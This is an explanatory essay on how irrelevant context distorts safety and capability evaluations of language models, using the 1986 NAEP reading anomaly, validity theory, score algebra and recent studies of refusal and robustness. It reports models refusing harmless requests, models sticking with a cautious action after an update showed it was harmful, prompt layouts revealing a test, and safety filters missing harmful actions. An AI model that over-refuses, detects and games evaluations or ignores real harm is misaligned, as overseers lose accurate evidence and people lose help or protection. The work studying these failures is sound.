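# How Irrelevant Context Distorts Safety Evaluations of Language Models

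## What safety scores measure and how test theory describes their errors

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to dangerous requests, or how much dangerous work someone could get out of it. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside institutes, regulators and customers read the results. The result is usually a number that depends partly on things unrelated to safety, such as an irrelevant passage earlier in the prompt, the length of that passage, the order of the answer options, or filler text. People who study school examinations met this problem long before language models existed. They call it construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than what the test was meant to measure. In one unusually well documented case, a national reading test went wrong even though its makers had reused the old questions.

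### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In the 1980s each round covered about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large test publisher, ran it under a government contract. The programme tracks whether children read better or worse than children of the same age used to. After the 1984 round, NAEP reported that reading had improved since 1971 but had levelled off in the 1980s. In the 1986 results, 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to read much worse than pupils of the same age had two years earlier, while 13-year-olds did slightly better.

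Mazzeo and von Davier's 2008 *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* describes a two-year fall in reading scores far larger than any other change in NAEP's record since 1971. NAEP's director did not believe the drops were real. If they had been, he said, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). The same pupils' results in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials told NAEP they had seen no such decline in their own reading tests.

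So officials looked for a mistake in the statistics, the sampling and the kinds of question. They also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset some of the pupils. None of these explained the result. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control "beyond any reasonable doubt". The remaining possibilities were small changes to the test itself, but officials could not estimate their effects from the existing data. Each group of pupils had taken a different version of the test, so a change in reading ability would have looked the same as an effect of the new version.

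Few people would think these changes worth recording. ETS had repeated passages and questions from 1984 but had broken up the original blocks, so questions appeared in different positions and alongside different questions. The reading blocks had shared a booklet with writing tasks in 1984, but in 1986 they shared one with mathematics and science, and for the oldest pupils with computing, history and literature too. Each block ran one or two minutes longer and held more questions. The ink was a different colour, the lines of the passages were a different length, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling an answer.

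*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department added two more possible causes. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the school year and included more background questions. The panel also noticed that the gap between strong and weak readers had widened, which the averages did not show. This suggested that the changes had hurt weak readers most. The panel thought the 1984 scores might have been too high as well, because tougher graduation rules could have pushed some weak 17-year-olds out of school and out of the sample. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that the schools' retreat from phonics could explain part of it. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, answered that curricula do not change that fast. Both positions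 were reasonable, and the 1986 data could not settle the dispute.

An experiment in 1988 measured the effect better. At each age, ETS drew two randomly equivalent samples of pupils and gave one the test with the 1984 booklets and procedures and the other the test with those of 1986. Any gap between their averages beyond sampling noise therefore had to come from the change in booklets and procedures. Mazzeo and von Davier report gaps of 2 to 8 points on the NAEP scale, which runs from 0 to 500, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. The gaps for 17-year-olds (0.22) and 13-year-olds (0.16) were both larger than any change in reading scores that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

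This is strong evidence that the test design contributed to the decline, but weaker evidence that it explains all of it. At age 9, where the 1986 results had also fallen markedly, the experiment found an effect of only about 0.05. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gives the full analysis. According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), reading had probably slipped a little at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The changed context of the questions probably accounted for the steep declines, but the results were still "not fully understood". NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its trend report for a second time. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) likewise attributes the drop only "in part" to the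 order and context of the questions.

The 13-year-olds' raw scores rose slightly in 1986, but their reading fell slightly in the corrected analysis. Both can be true only if the new booklets raised scores at that age, while they lowered scores among 17-year-olds. A change in context can therefore raise one group's scores and lower another's, rather than shifting everyone's by the same amount. Nobody at ETS had predicted the direction of the effect for each group.

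The 1990 analysis ended with a rule that testers still repeat: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to Mazzeo and von Davier, NAEP now assumes that any change might matter until evidence shows otherwise, and it carries questions forward only in intact blocks. When it has to alter the design, it runs a "bridge study" modelled on the 1988 experiment, giving the old and new versions to equivalent groups. But Ho, an education researcher at Harvard, points out that what students learn keeps changing, so a frozen test becomes a poorer measure of what they are learning now. *Rethinking "Standardization" in Testing* (2025) cites the rule as the basis of NAEP's fixed conditions and then questions it. People who maintain a language-model benchmark for more than a year face the same dilemma.

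### The parts of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is structured much like a school test. It consists of *items*, each of which is one request or question. For example, to test whether a model will help people commit petty fraud, an item might ask it to write twenty one-star reviews of the bakery across the street, each in the voice of a different customer.

The model always receives an item with some *context*, which can include the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents the user has pasted in, worked examples, and the layout of the answer options. The context corresponds to the NAEP booklet. The model receives the item and context as one sequence of text, with no physical boundary between the part the evaluator cares about and the rest.

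The model then produces a *response*. Most systems pick each word partly at random, so the same input can yield a refusal on one run and twenty reviews on the next. A *grader* labels the response as refusing, complying, correct or something in between. The grader may be a person, a simple program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a second language model with marking instructions. Finally, the evaluator combines the labels into an *aggregate score*, usually an average over several hundred items.

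Safety evaluations mostly use four kinds of score. The examples in the table are deliberately mild, but real evaluations apply the same calculations to requests about subjects such as weapons and hacking.

| Score | Definition | A tame example | Less worrying when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Share of harmful requests that the model declines | The model declines 45 of 50 requests for fake reviews and similar small frauds: 90% | Higher |
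| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model declines | The model declines 3 of 50 questions such as how to kill a frozen program on a laptop: 6% | Lower |
| Harm score | How far an agent gets with a harmful task, from 0 to 1 | A rubric gives 0.25 each for finding the bakery's page, drafting the reviews, opening false accounts and posting. The agent completes the first two steps and stops: 0.5 | Lower |
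| Accuracy on dangerous-capability questions | Share of questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly | A safe stand-in asks which of four warning symbols means "flammable". The model gets 40 of 50 such questions right: 80%, where guessing would give 25% | Lower |

The refusal scores measure how a model responds to a request, while accuracy on dangerous-capability questions measures what it knows, whether or not it would share that knowledge. An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, instead of only replying in text. An agent's harm score depends on both its behavior and its knowledge, because it can end with a score of 0.5 either by declining to continue or by failing to work out how to open an account.

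That mixture makes the grader important. Suppose that a long, irrelevant article precedes the request for fake reviews, and the model summarizes the article, neither writing the reviews nor refusing to. A grader that checks only for fake reviews finds none and records a harmless outcome, which improves the model's harm score. A grader that checks for an explicit refusal also finds none and records a failure to refuse. The model looks safer on one score and more dangerous on the other, but neither result reflects its disposition towards fraud.

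### Two ways for a score to mislead

An evaluator uses the bakery test to learn about something more general than bakeries, perhaps the model's tendency to refuse requests that would harm a third party. That tendency is the *construct*, the attribute the test is meant to measure. The evaluator can't observe it directly and has to infer it from 50 responses.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support that inference. The modern account of it draws heavily on the work of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. For example, the 90% refusal rate in the table may be good evidence that a model declines short, blunt requests for help with petty fraud, but it is much weaker evidence that a company can safely give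 the same model access to its staff's email for a week. Describing a benchmark as "validated" is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the claim it supports.

Messick named two major threats to validity and thought both were at work in every assessment. The first is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. For example, a safety test that consists entirely of one-line prompts underrepresents a construct that includes behaviour in long sessions. The second is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which the test is too broad. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a study of school testing, describes such a test as measuring more than its intended construct.

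He divided the irrelevant part by direction. *Construct-irrelevant difficulty* makes a task harder for reasons outside the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly hard prose, on which poor readers score below what they know. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* makes a task easier for such reasons, as when a clue in the format gives away the answer or a musician taking a sight-reading test has already practised the piece. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer case. On a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, a candidate can paste the task into the assistant and hand in its answer, and the score then measures the assistant. The paper follows Haladyna and Downing (2004) in treating test-wiseness and cheating as the classic sources of unearned marks.

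Both kinds of error also occur in tests of language models. A distracting passage before a chemistry question is irrelevant difficulty if the claim is about what the model knows about chemistry. A test question that was also in the model's training data is irrelevant easiness, like the musician's familiar piece. Irrelevant difficulty in a school test is unfair to the pupil, but in a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look less capable than it is, which harms the people who relied on the reassuring result.

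Which influences count as irrelevant depends on the claim under test. Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in explaining mathematics, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power", a broader attribute. An irrelevant document in the prompt is a similar case, since real users often paste in irrelevant documents.

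Reducing one of the two threats can also worsen the other. An evaluator who strips the prompt down to the bare request removes much of the irrelevant influence but no longer tests the model under conditions that resemble its actual use.

### Why a reliable score can be invalid

A little algebra separates the errors that more testing will cure from those it will not. Write the observed score as a sum:

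X = C + I + E

X is the score the evaluator reports. C is the contribution of the construct. I is the systematic irrelevant influence, such as the effect of an unrelated article placed before every item. E is random error, which varies between runs, for instance because the model samples different wordings. It averages to zero over many runs.

Classical test theory, the standard account of test scores for most of the twentieth century, uses only two terms. It writes X = T + E and calls T the *true score*, a name that has misled many people. T is the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test, so it includes everything that stays the same across repetitions. The irrelevant influence I is therefore part of the "true" score, and T = C + I.

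Now run the same test n times and average the results. C is the same in every run, and so is I, because the same article stands in front of the same items. The average is therefore

C + I + (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)/n

Only the last term changes with n. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their average has standard deviation s/√n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the term I stays the same.

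Suppose a model would refuse 90% of harmful requests under the conditions that the claim is about, but the evaluator's template puts an unrelated article before each request, which lowers refusals by 12 percentage points. If a single run has a random error of 4 points, one run might give 75% and another 82%, and the evaluator would sensibly hesitate to trust either result. Averaging 25 runs reduces the random error to 4/√25 = 0.8 points and gives a score close to 78%, with a 95% interval of about 76.4% to 79.6%. The evaluator is now much more confident in a score that is still about 12 points too low. If the model is set to always pick the most probable next word, nearly every run gives the same result, so E is close to zero and the score looks reliable after a single run.

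*Reliability* is the technical word for this kind of steadiness. Peh and colleagues give the usual formula, the variance of T divided by the variance of X, where variance measures how widely scores spread across test-takers (here, models). Suppose a group of models takes a test, and the variance in their scores consists of 40 units from the construct, 50 from irrelevant influence and 10 from random error, with the three parts uncorrelated. Reliability is (40 + 50)/100 = 0.90, which would please most testers. Ten repetitions cut the error variance from 10 to 1, and reliability rises to 90/91, or 0.99. But the construct's share of the variance rises only from 40% to 40/91, or about 44%. More than half of the variance between models still comes from their sensitivity to the template. This irrelevant influence, which Messick called "excess reliable variance", counts towards reliability just as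 the construct does.

Adding more items does not remove the error that context causes if all the items appear in the same context. NAEP tested a national sample of tens of thousands, and its random error was small enough to detect changes of a few points, but it still nearly reported a collapse in reading ability that had mostly not happened.

If the template lowered every model's score by exactly 12 points, the I term would add nothing to the differences between models. Their ranking would stay the same, and only claims about absolute levels ("this model refuses at least 85% of harmful requests") would fail. The NAEP results suggest that a uniform shift can't be assumed, since the same booklets moved two age groups' scores in opposite directions. The equation has no term for construct underrepresentation. C stands for the construct as the test samples it, so if the test consists of one-line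 prompts, C covers only one-line prompts, however accurately it is estimated.

Changing only the context exposes I, which is why the 1988 experiment worked. The group with the old booklets averaged C + I(old) and the group with the new booklets averaged C + I(new), each with a little noise. Random assignment made C the same in both groups, so subtracting the first average from the second removed C and left I(new) − I(old), the 2 to 8 points. The experiment is even easier with a language model, because the same model can take both versions of the test and retain no memory of the first.

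I is a fixed bias within a single template, but it is closer to random error across all the templates an evaluator might have chosen. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of the programme's technical documentation, accordingly puts the lesson of 1986 under "random error". An evaluator can therefore average some of I away by drawing a fresh context for each run, an idea that generalizability theory formalizes in a variance model. The subtraction gives only the difference between two contexts, however many pupils are tested, and cannot identify either context as undistorted. Reading questions that follow a writing task are in a context just as much as those that follow a page of mathematics, so coming first did not make the 1984 booklet neutral.

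## Deciding which parts of the context belong to the measurement

ETS learned from the 1988 experiment how far the change of booklets had moved the scores, but not which booklet's scores to trust. That depends on what the scores are for, and the same is true of prompts. A passage is irrelevant only to a particular claim, so an evaluator who hasn't stated the claim can't tell which parts of the context are relevant.

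Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is hard prose in a test of subject knowledge. That difficulty can become relevant when the same pupils' scores on the same test are used for a different purpose. Suppose a college only wants to predict who will pass its chemistry course, and passing requires reading a thick textbook. Reading skill then helps to predict who will pass, and Messick would count it as valid.

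### From responses to a decision

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this idea into a procedure. Before defending a score, the tester writes out an *interpretation/use argument*, which lists each step of reasoning from the test-takers' performance to the decision based on it, along with the assumptions behind each step. The tester then looks for evidence to support the weakest parts of the argument. Messick describes how Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick thought these still left a gap, because a total score can hide weakness in some algebra skills behind strength in others. An average refusal rate has the same flaw. A model that refuses all 40 harmful requests in short prompts but only 5 of 10 in long ones still scores 90%.

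The argument usually has four steps. Suppose a company wants a model to read and answer its staff's email, and its evidence is the model's 90% refusal rate on petty fraud.

The first step, *scoring*, assigns a label to a response on the assumption that the label captures what matters in the response. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, lists the wording of items and the choice and training of raters among the evidence for this assumption. Context can cause the grader to mislabel a response. If a chapter of a novel precedes the request for fake reviews, and a shopkeeper in the chapter says "I can't help with that", the model may quote the line while it writes the reviews. A grader that searches for the phrase then records a refusal.

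*Generalization* is the inference from the model's 50 responses to the responses it would have given on every task the test could equally well have included. Kane called this set of tasks the universe of generalization. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* explains that in a school examination, the syllabus sets the limits of this universe. A safety test has no syllabus, so the evaluator has to decide which requests the universe contains and what text may surround them. If it contains prompts with pasted documents, 50 bare requests are a poor sample of it because none of them includes a document.

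*Extrapolation* extends further, to what Kane called the target domain, which is all the tasks that draw on the trait, including those no test would contain. The primer treats the authenticity of the context as part of this step. The company has to assume that a model that declines to write fake reviews in a test prompt will also decline when the request arrives in the ninth email of a thread, after four days of invoices and calendar entries.

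The final step is the *decision*, which depends on all the earlier steps. The company must also weigh the harm from a fraud the model assists against the nuisance of refused office work. The company controls some of the context, too. If it clears the model's history after every email, it no longer needs evidence about week-long histories.

### A question for sorting the material

For each piece of context, an evaluator can ask whether a model with the same level of the construct should respond differently if that context changed. Answering this takes a judgment about the right response, since experiments can show only whether the response does change.

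If part of the context affects what the model ought to do, it belongs to the test item, and changing it creates a new item with a new correct answer. Material that has no bearing on what the model ought to do stays in the test only if the evaluation's claim covers situations in which such material is present. In that case the evaluator varies it, and otherwise removes it.

An unrelated novel chapter is the easy case because it doesn't change the right response. If a user pastes one in before asking for fake reviews, the reviews are still just as dishonest. The chapter belongs in a test of a reading app whose users regularly paste in chapters, but not in a test of how a model handles bare requests.

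A long agent transcript, the record of an agent's tool calls, their results and the user's messages, usually contains both relevant and irrelevant context. Suppose an agent has spent 300 steps rebuilding a bakery's website when someone asks it to write twenty reviews. Its response should not depend on the server logs or image names, but it should depend heavily on a message at step 40 in which the owner explains that the reviews are dummy text for a layout test and will never go online. Anyone who pads harmful requests with real transcripts therefore has to read the transcripts first, because some may contain context that makes a request harmless. The agent's own earlier conduct is harder to classify. If it wrote one misleading review at step 200, the request at step 300 is just as dishonest, and the agent should still decline. But an evaluator studying whether misconduct builds up over a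 session should vary that earlier conduct.

Retrieved documents, which a search system fetches and adds to the prompt, raise Messick's textbook problem again. Suppose that, for the warning-symbol quiz in the table of scores, the system retrieves a chart with the answers. An evaluator who wants to measure what the model has learned must remove the chart, because it gives away the answers. But if the evaluator wants to measure what somebody could find out with the whole product, the chart is part of that product, and removing it will underestimate the danger.

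People disagree about whether system prompts, the operator's standing instructions, belong to the measurement. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with "You are a friendly assistant" should not affect whether a model helps with fraud. But a system prompt might explain that the operator trains software to detect fake reviews and needs labelled examples. Many people would then want the model to write the fake reviews, while others would point out that anyone can type such an explanation. They disagree about the construct, which could be a tendency to avoid producing a certain kind of text or to avoid serving a certain purpose. The sorting question can't settle that, but asking it shows the evaluator which definition is missing.

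### When new information reverses the safe action

A model should sometimes change its behaviour when the context changes. Choi and Kwon (2026) tested such situations in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. In one scenario, a background process is writing heavily to a company's file server at the hour of the nightly archive job, and the cautious choice is to log it and wait for a human. Then a monitor reports that the process is overwriting files with scrambled content and adding ".locked" to their names, more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. That looks like ransomware, so waiting is now the harmful choice.

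Choi and Kwon's main experiment used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from PacifAIst, a benchmark in which an AI's own survival, resources or goals may conflict with human safety. For each dilemma, a language model wrote a "situational update" that made a different option the best one. Twelve models, released between 2024 and 2026, answered each dilemma with and without the update. Choi and Kwon defined a model's "brittle safety rate" as the share of dilemmas it had answered correctly without the update for which it gave the same answer with the update.

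Results on 125 dilemmas about scarce resources show why the distinction matters. Without updates, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 120 and Qwen3-32B on 117, so their accuracy was nearly the same. After the updates, Llama kept its old answer on 108 of its 120 (90%) and Qwen on 16 of its 117 (13.7%). A robustness check that counted every changed answer as an error would have scored Llama much higher.

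Across all 351 dilemmas, the twelve models averaged 32.4%, against 15.1% on two commonsense quizzes that got the same treatment. Choi and Kwon conclude that models are more rigid about safety than about other things. The size of that gap is doubtful because their commonsense updates had to point clearly to one new answer, while the safety updates could stay ethically complicated. Easier commonsense updates would produce a gap in the direction they found, although they argue that this difference makes their comparison conservative. A better comparison used 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios, matched for template, number of options and approximate length. The gap there was 11.9 percentage points across four models, and two of the models accounted for most of it. Models do seem more rigid about safety, though probably by less than the first comparison suggests.

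Misunderstanding does not explain most of the failures. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models what the old action would now lead to. In 271 of the 320 cases where the models had chosen that action, they predicted the harm correctly.

Distrust explains some of these failures. The researchers added a single clause to the system prompt for seven of the models. The average brittle safety rate was 25.0% without the clause, 22.5% when the update was described as verified and 44.4% when it was described as unverified. Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate went from 17.2% to 78.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of the 21 failures examined. This is not obviously a fault, since an attacker would write just this kind of unsigned note to get an AI to take a step it would normally avoid. Choi and Kwon accept that part of the brittleness they measured may be reasonable scepticism.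 In a separate set of 24 scenarios like the ransomware one, where the news came from sensors and monitors, models rarely stuck with the old action. The update and any information about who vouches for it are therefore part of the item. Without that information, the evaluator can't be sure what the correct answer is.

The same 24 scenarios show that a grader needs the context too. Three automatic safety filters that were given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, since "log it and wait" looks harmless by itself. A language model that was given both the action and the current state of the system caught all of them. This is a best-case result, because the model was given the information that defined the trap.

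### Irrelevant difficulty and easiness in a refusal rate

When the score is a share of correct answers, irrelevant difficulty is easy to recognize. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning questions. The instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north", so a model that obeyed the instructions got those questions wrong. Of the 53 models in the study, 47 scored zero on all 52.

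When a test measures refusal rate, the model succeeds on a harmful request by declining it. Irrelevant difficulty is anything outside the construct that makes declining less likely. For example, a long chapter might bury the request so that the model overlooks what is wrong with it. The refusal rate is then too low, and the model looks more dangerous than it is under the conditions of the claim. Irrelevant easiness makes declining more likely. A murder in the chapter might make the model more cautious, or the layout might reveal that the prompt is a test. The refusal rate is then too high, which falsely reassures anyone who relies on it. In a dangerous-capability test, irrelevant difficulty causes the false reassurance, so an evaluator can't use the same rule of thumb for both kinds of score.

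Irrelevant easiness is also harder to notice in a refusal test, because it looks like good behaviour. Including harmless requests helps to expose it. Suppose a model with no added text declines 45 of 50 harmful requests and 3 of 50 harmless ones, and with the murder chapter in front it declines 49 and 12. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 90% to 98%, but its over-refusal rate rises from 6% to 24%, so the gap between them shrinks from 84 points to 74. The model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models, where those that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones. An evaluator who tests contexts only on harmful requests can easily mistake a general tendency to refuse for safety.

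### Whether a long context is noise

People who evaluate models disagree about what to do with long contexts. Some see them as noise and would remove them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, provides the best support for this view with its rule: "Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". The review recommends testing any side skill separately and adjusting the main score for it. For example, if a benchmark requires background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, the evaluator should first check whether the model has that knowledge. The review also warns that complicated instructions can lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. By the same reasoning, keeping track of 100 pages is a side skill that should be tested separately from refusal. This separation gives the evaluator a better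 idea of what has got worse when a score falls.

The opposing view is that tests should reflect how people use agents. By the time anyone asks a working agent for fake reviews, it has read web pages, error messages and its own earlier notes. A bare request tests a situation that rarely arises, so removing the context also removes part of what the test is meant to measure. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 of them (68%) relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, which they consider far from real safety-critical use. They object to missing interaction more than missing length, but a test with one short exchange lacks both. The review by Bean and colleagues also supports this view, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks it covered used complete real-world tasks.

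Much of this dispute goes away once somebody writes the claim down.

| Claim | What to do with long, unrelated text |
|---|---|
| The model knows which warning symbol means "flammable" | Remove it. A wrong answer after 100 pages is weak evidence of ignorance |
| The model declines one-off requests for petty fraud in a chat window | Remove it, unless users of that chat window often paste in documents |
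| This email assistant declines such requests at any point in a working week | Keep it, and vary it |
| In this product, the new version declines as often as the old one | Keep it, and give both versions the same samples |
| The model is safe | Undecidable until somebody adds where, for whom and against what |

Even a careful claim leaves some cases unresolved. Suppose a model declines a bare request but complies after 100 pages because it has lost track of what the user is asking. Its tendency to refuse may have weakened, or it may still be there but hidden by a failure of attention. The difference hardly matters to the company with the email assistant, because the fraud happens either way, so the people who want long contexts in the test have the better argument here. But a researcher trying to fix the model needs to know which explanation is right, because training it to be more careful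 is different from training it to read better.

It is also unsettled which long contexts to use. Nobody can list every session a product will have, and a new product has had none. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing on real conversations between users and chatbots, but acknowledge that privacy limits what researchers can collect. An invented transcript may be no closer to real use than a bare request. Realistic material also brings its own irrelevant clues, a risk that Messick thought especially important in lifelike simulations. For example, if the harmful request in every test transcript follows an abrupt change of subject, a model can learn to react to the change.

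### How often benchmarks define what they measure

An evaluator can decide which parts of the context belong to the measurement only if the benchmark defines what it measures. Bean and colleagues searched more than 46,000 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 for new benchmarks, and 29 specialists read the 445 that qualified. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, often aimed at disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Of the 445 papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. These percentages are approximate, because two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is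 perfect. The review may also have missed tests that AI companies release without peer review.

A benchmark can define harm well without specifying the context of its requests. Yu and colleagues examined AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its categories of harm from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, so readers can tell whose definition of harm it applies. Only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks in the review based their definitions or measures on an outside framework or standard. But AIR 2024 poses every request in a single turn, and its categories don't cover the circumstances in which a model receives a request.

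Desai and colleagues studied the consequences of vague definitions. Benchmark descriptions were often so loose that the researchers had to group the benchmarks under concepts such as refusal and bias themselves, though they did not count how many had vague definitions. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable, and compared the rest. If two benchmarks measure the same tendency, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. The correlations among refusal benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. How answers were formatted and scored predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as well as whether they shared a concept. When the researchers separated the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

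The benchmarks may correlate weakly because refusal is several tendencies under one name, as Desai and colleagues suggest, and two sound tests of different tendencies need not agree. The benchmarks may also be poor measures, and without definitions nobody can tell these explanations apart. Long sessions can't be responsible for the disagreement, because the researchers had left out every multi-turn benchmark to save computing time.

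## Measuring the effect of irrelevant text on capability scores

Once an evaluator has decided that some context is irrelevant to a claim, the next step is to measure how much that context changes the score. Capability tests are the easiest place to start because most of their questions have one correct answer, which leaves the grader little to interpret.

### Why a capability score matters to safety

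AI companies use capability scores to decide which precautions a model needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers most often express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

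Crossing a capability threshold can disrupt a developer's training plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Because of this and a recent security incident, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, concluded after further evaluations that Astra had reached that level. In the autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorted many of its capability tests by the threshold they inform, with separate groups for High and Critical biological capabilities.

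Some proposed thresholds depend on the difference between two scores, so an error in either one matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved on earlier models fast enough to suggest that AI was automating AI research. The threshold is five times a reference rate of progress on a capability index. Mythos scored 161, which was 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier, a rate of progress 2.66 times the reference. Compared with a model released 61 days earlier that scored 152, the rate was 3.29 times the reference. Neither rate crosses the threshold, but an error of about 5 points in the 9-point gap would have pushed the second rate past it, while the first would take an error of about 14 points. This is a good reason for the paper's rule against comparing models released less than three months apart.

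### Measuring each question separately

Early experiments on irrelevant text mainly measured average scores. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to arithmetic problems, and the models' accuracy fell substantially. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, lengthened reasoning problems with filler text, and accuracy fell there too. Models have improved a great deal since then, and irrelevant text now hardly changes the average scores of many of them. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang argue that this stability is misleading because the average hides large changes on individual questions.

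The researchers invented words by combining random letters, removed any that were real English, and strung the rest together into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The passages contain no facts, hints or instructions, so they should not affect the answer to any question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with a nonsense passage in front of it.

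Let sᵢ be the share of correct answers to question i without the passage and sᵢ′ the share with it. The per-question change is

Δᵢ = sᵢ′ − sᵢ

The first measure, *instability* (INS), is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|)/N

The second, *worst-tail degradation* (WTD), is the average loss among the questions that the passage harmed most, usually the worst 10%. If the worst group contains m questions,

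WTD = −(sum of Δᵢ over the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ)/m

A test of five questions shows how these measures can differ from the average.

| Question | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The average change is 0, so a reader who saw only the two averages would conclude that the passage had no effect. INS is (0 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/5 = 0.16. Ten per cent of five questions rounds up to one, so WTD is the loss on question 2, or 0.4. With the passage, the model answers question 2 correctly half as often, which matters to anyone who relies on it for that kind of question.

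### Subtracting the noise

Neither measure can average out to zero, even when the passage has no effect, a flaw that doesn't show up in the toy example. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the passage. In 20 attempts each way, it might get 12 right without the passage and 8 right with it, an apparent loss of 0.2. On another question, chance might produce an apparent gain. The average change cancels these errors, but INS discards their signs and adds them up.

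With 20 attempts, the measured accuracy on such a question has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 0.11, and the standard deviation of the difference between two such measurements is 0.16. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, so a test made up entirely of these questions would have an INS of about 13% even if the passage had no effect. Chance inflates WTD even more because WTD selects the questions with the largest apparent losses. In the worst tenth, those losses would average about 28 points.

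Zhang and colleagues estimate this *noise floor* with a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data to imitate repeated experiments. They generate 1,000 artificial experiments in which the passage has no effect, measure how much INS and WTD appear anyway, and subtract that amount. The correction is large. On GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an observed WTD of 28.9% and a noise floor of 16.8%, so its corrected WTD was 12.1%, less than half the observed value.

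Subtraction probably removes slightly too much, because on some questions luck partly cancels a real change, making the observed total smaller than the real change plus the noise. The researchers also tried picking the worst questions on half of the trials and measuring their loss on the other half. A question that was merely unlucky in the first half has no reason to be unlucky again. This method gives a higher WTD than subtraction for all eight models on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so the published figures are unlikely to be an artefact of picking the worst cases.

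### Large changes behind stable averages

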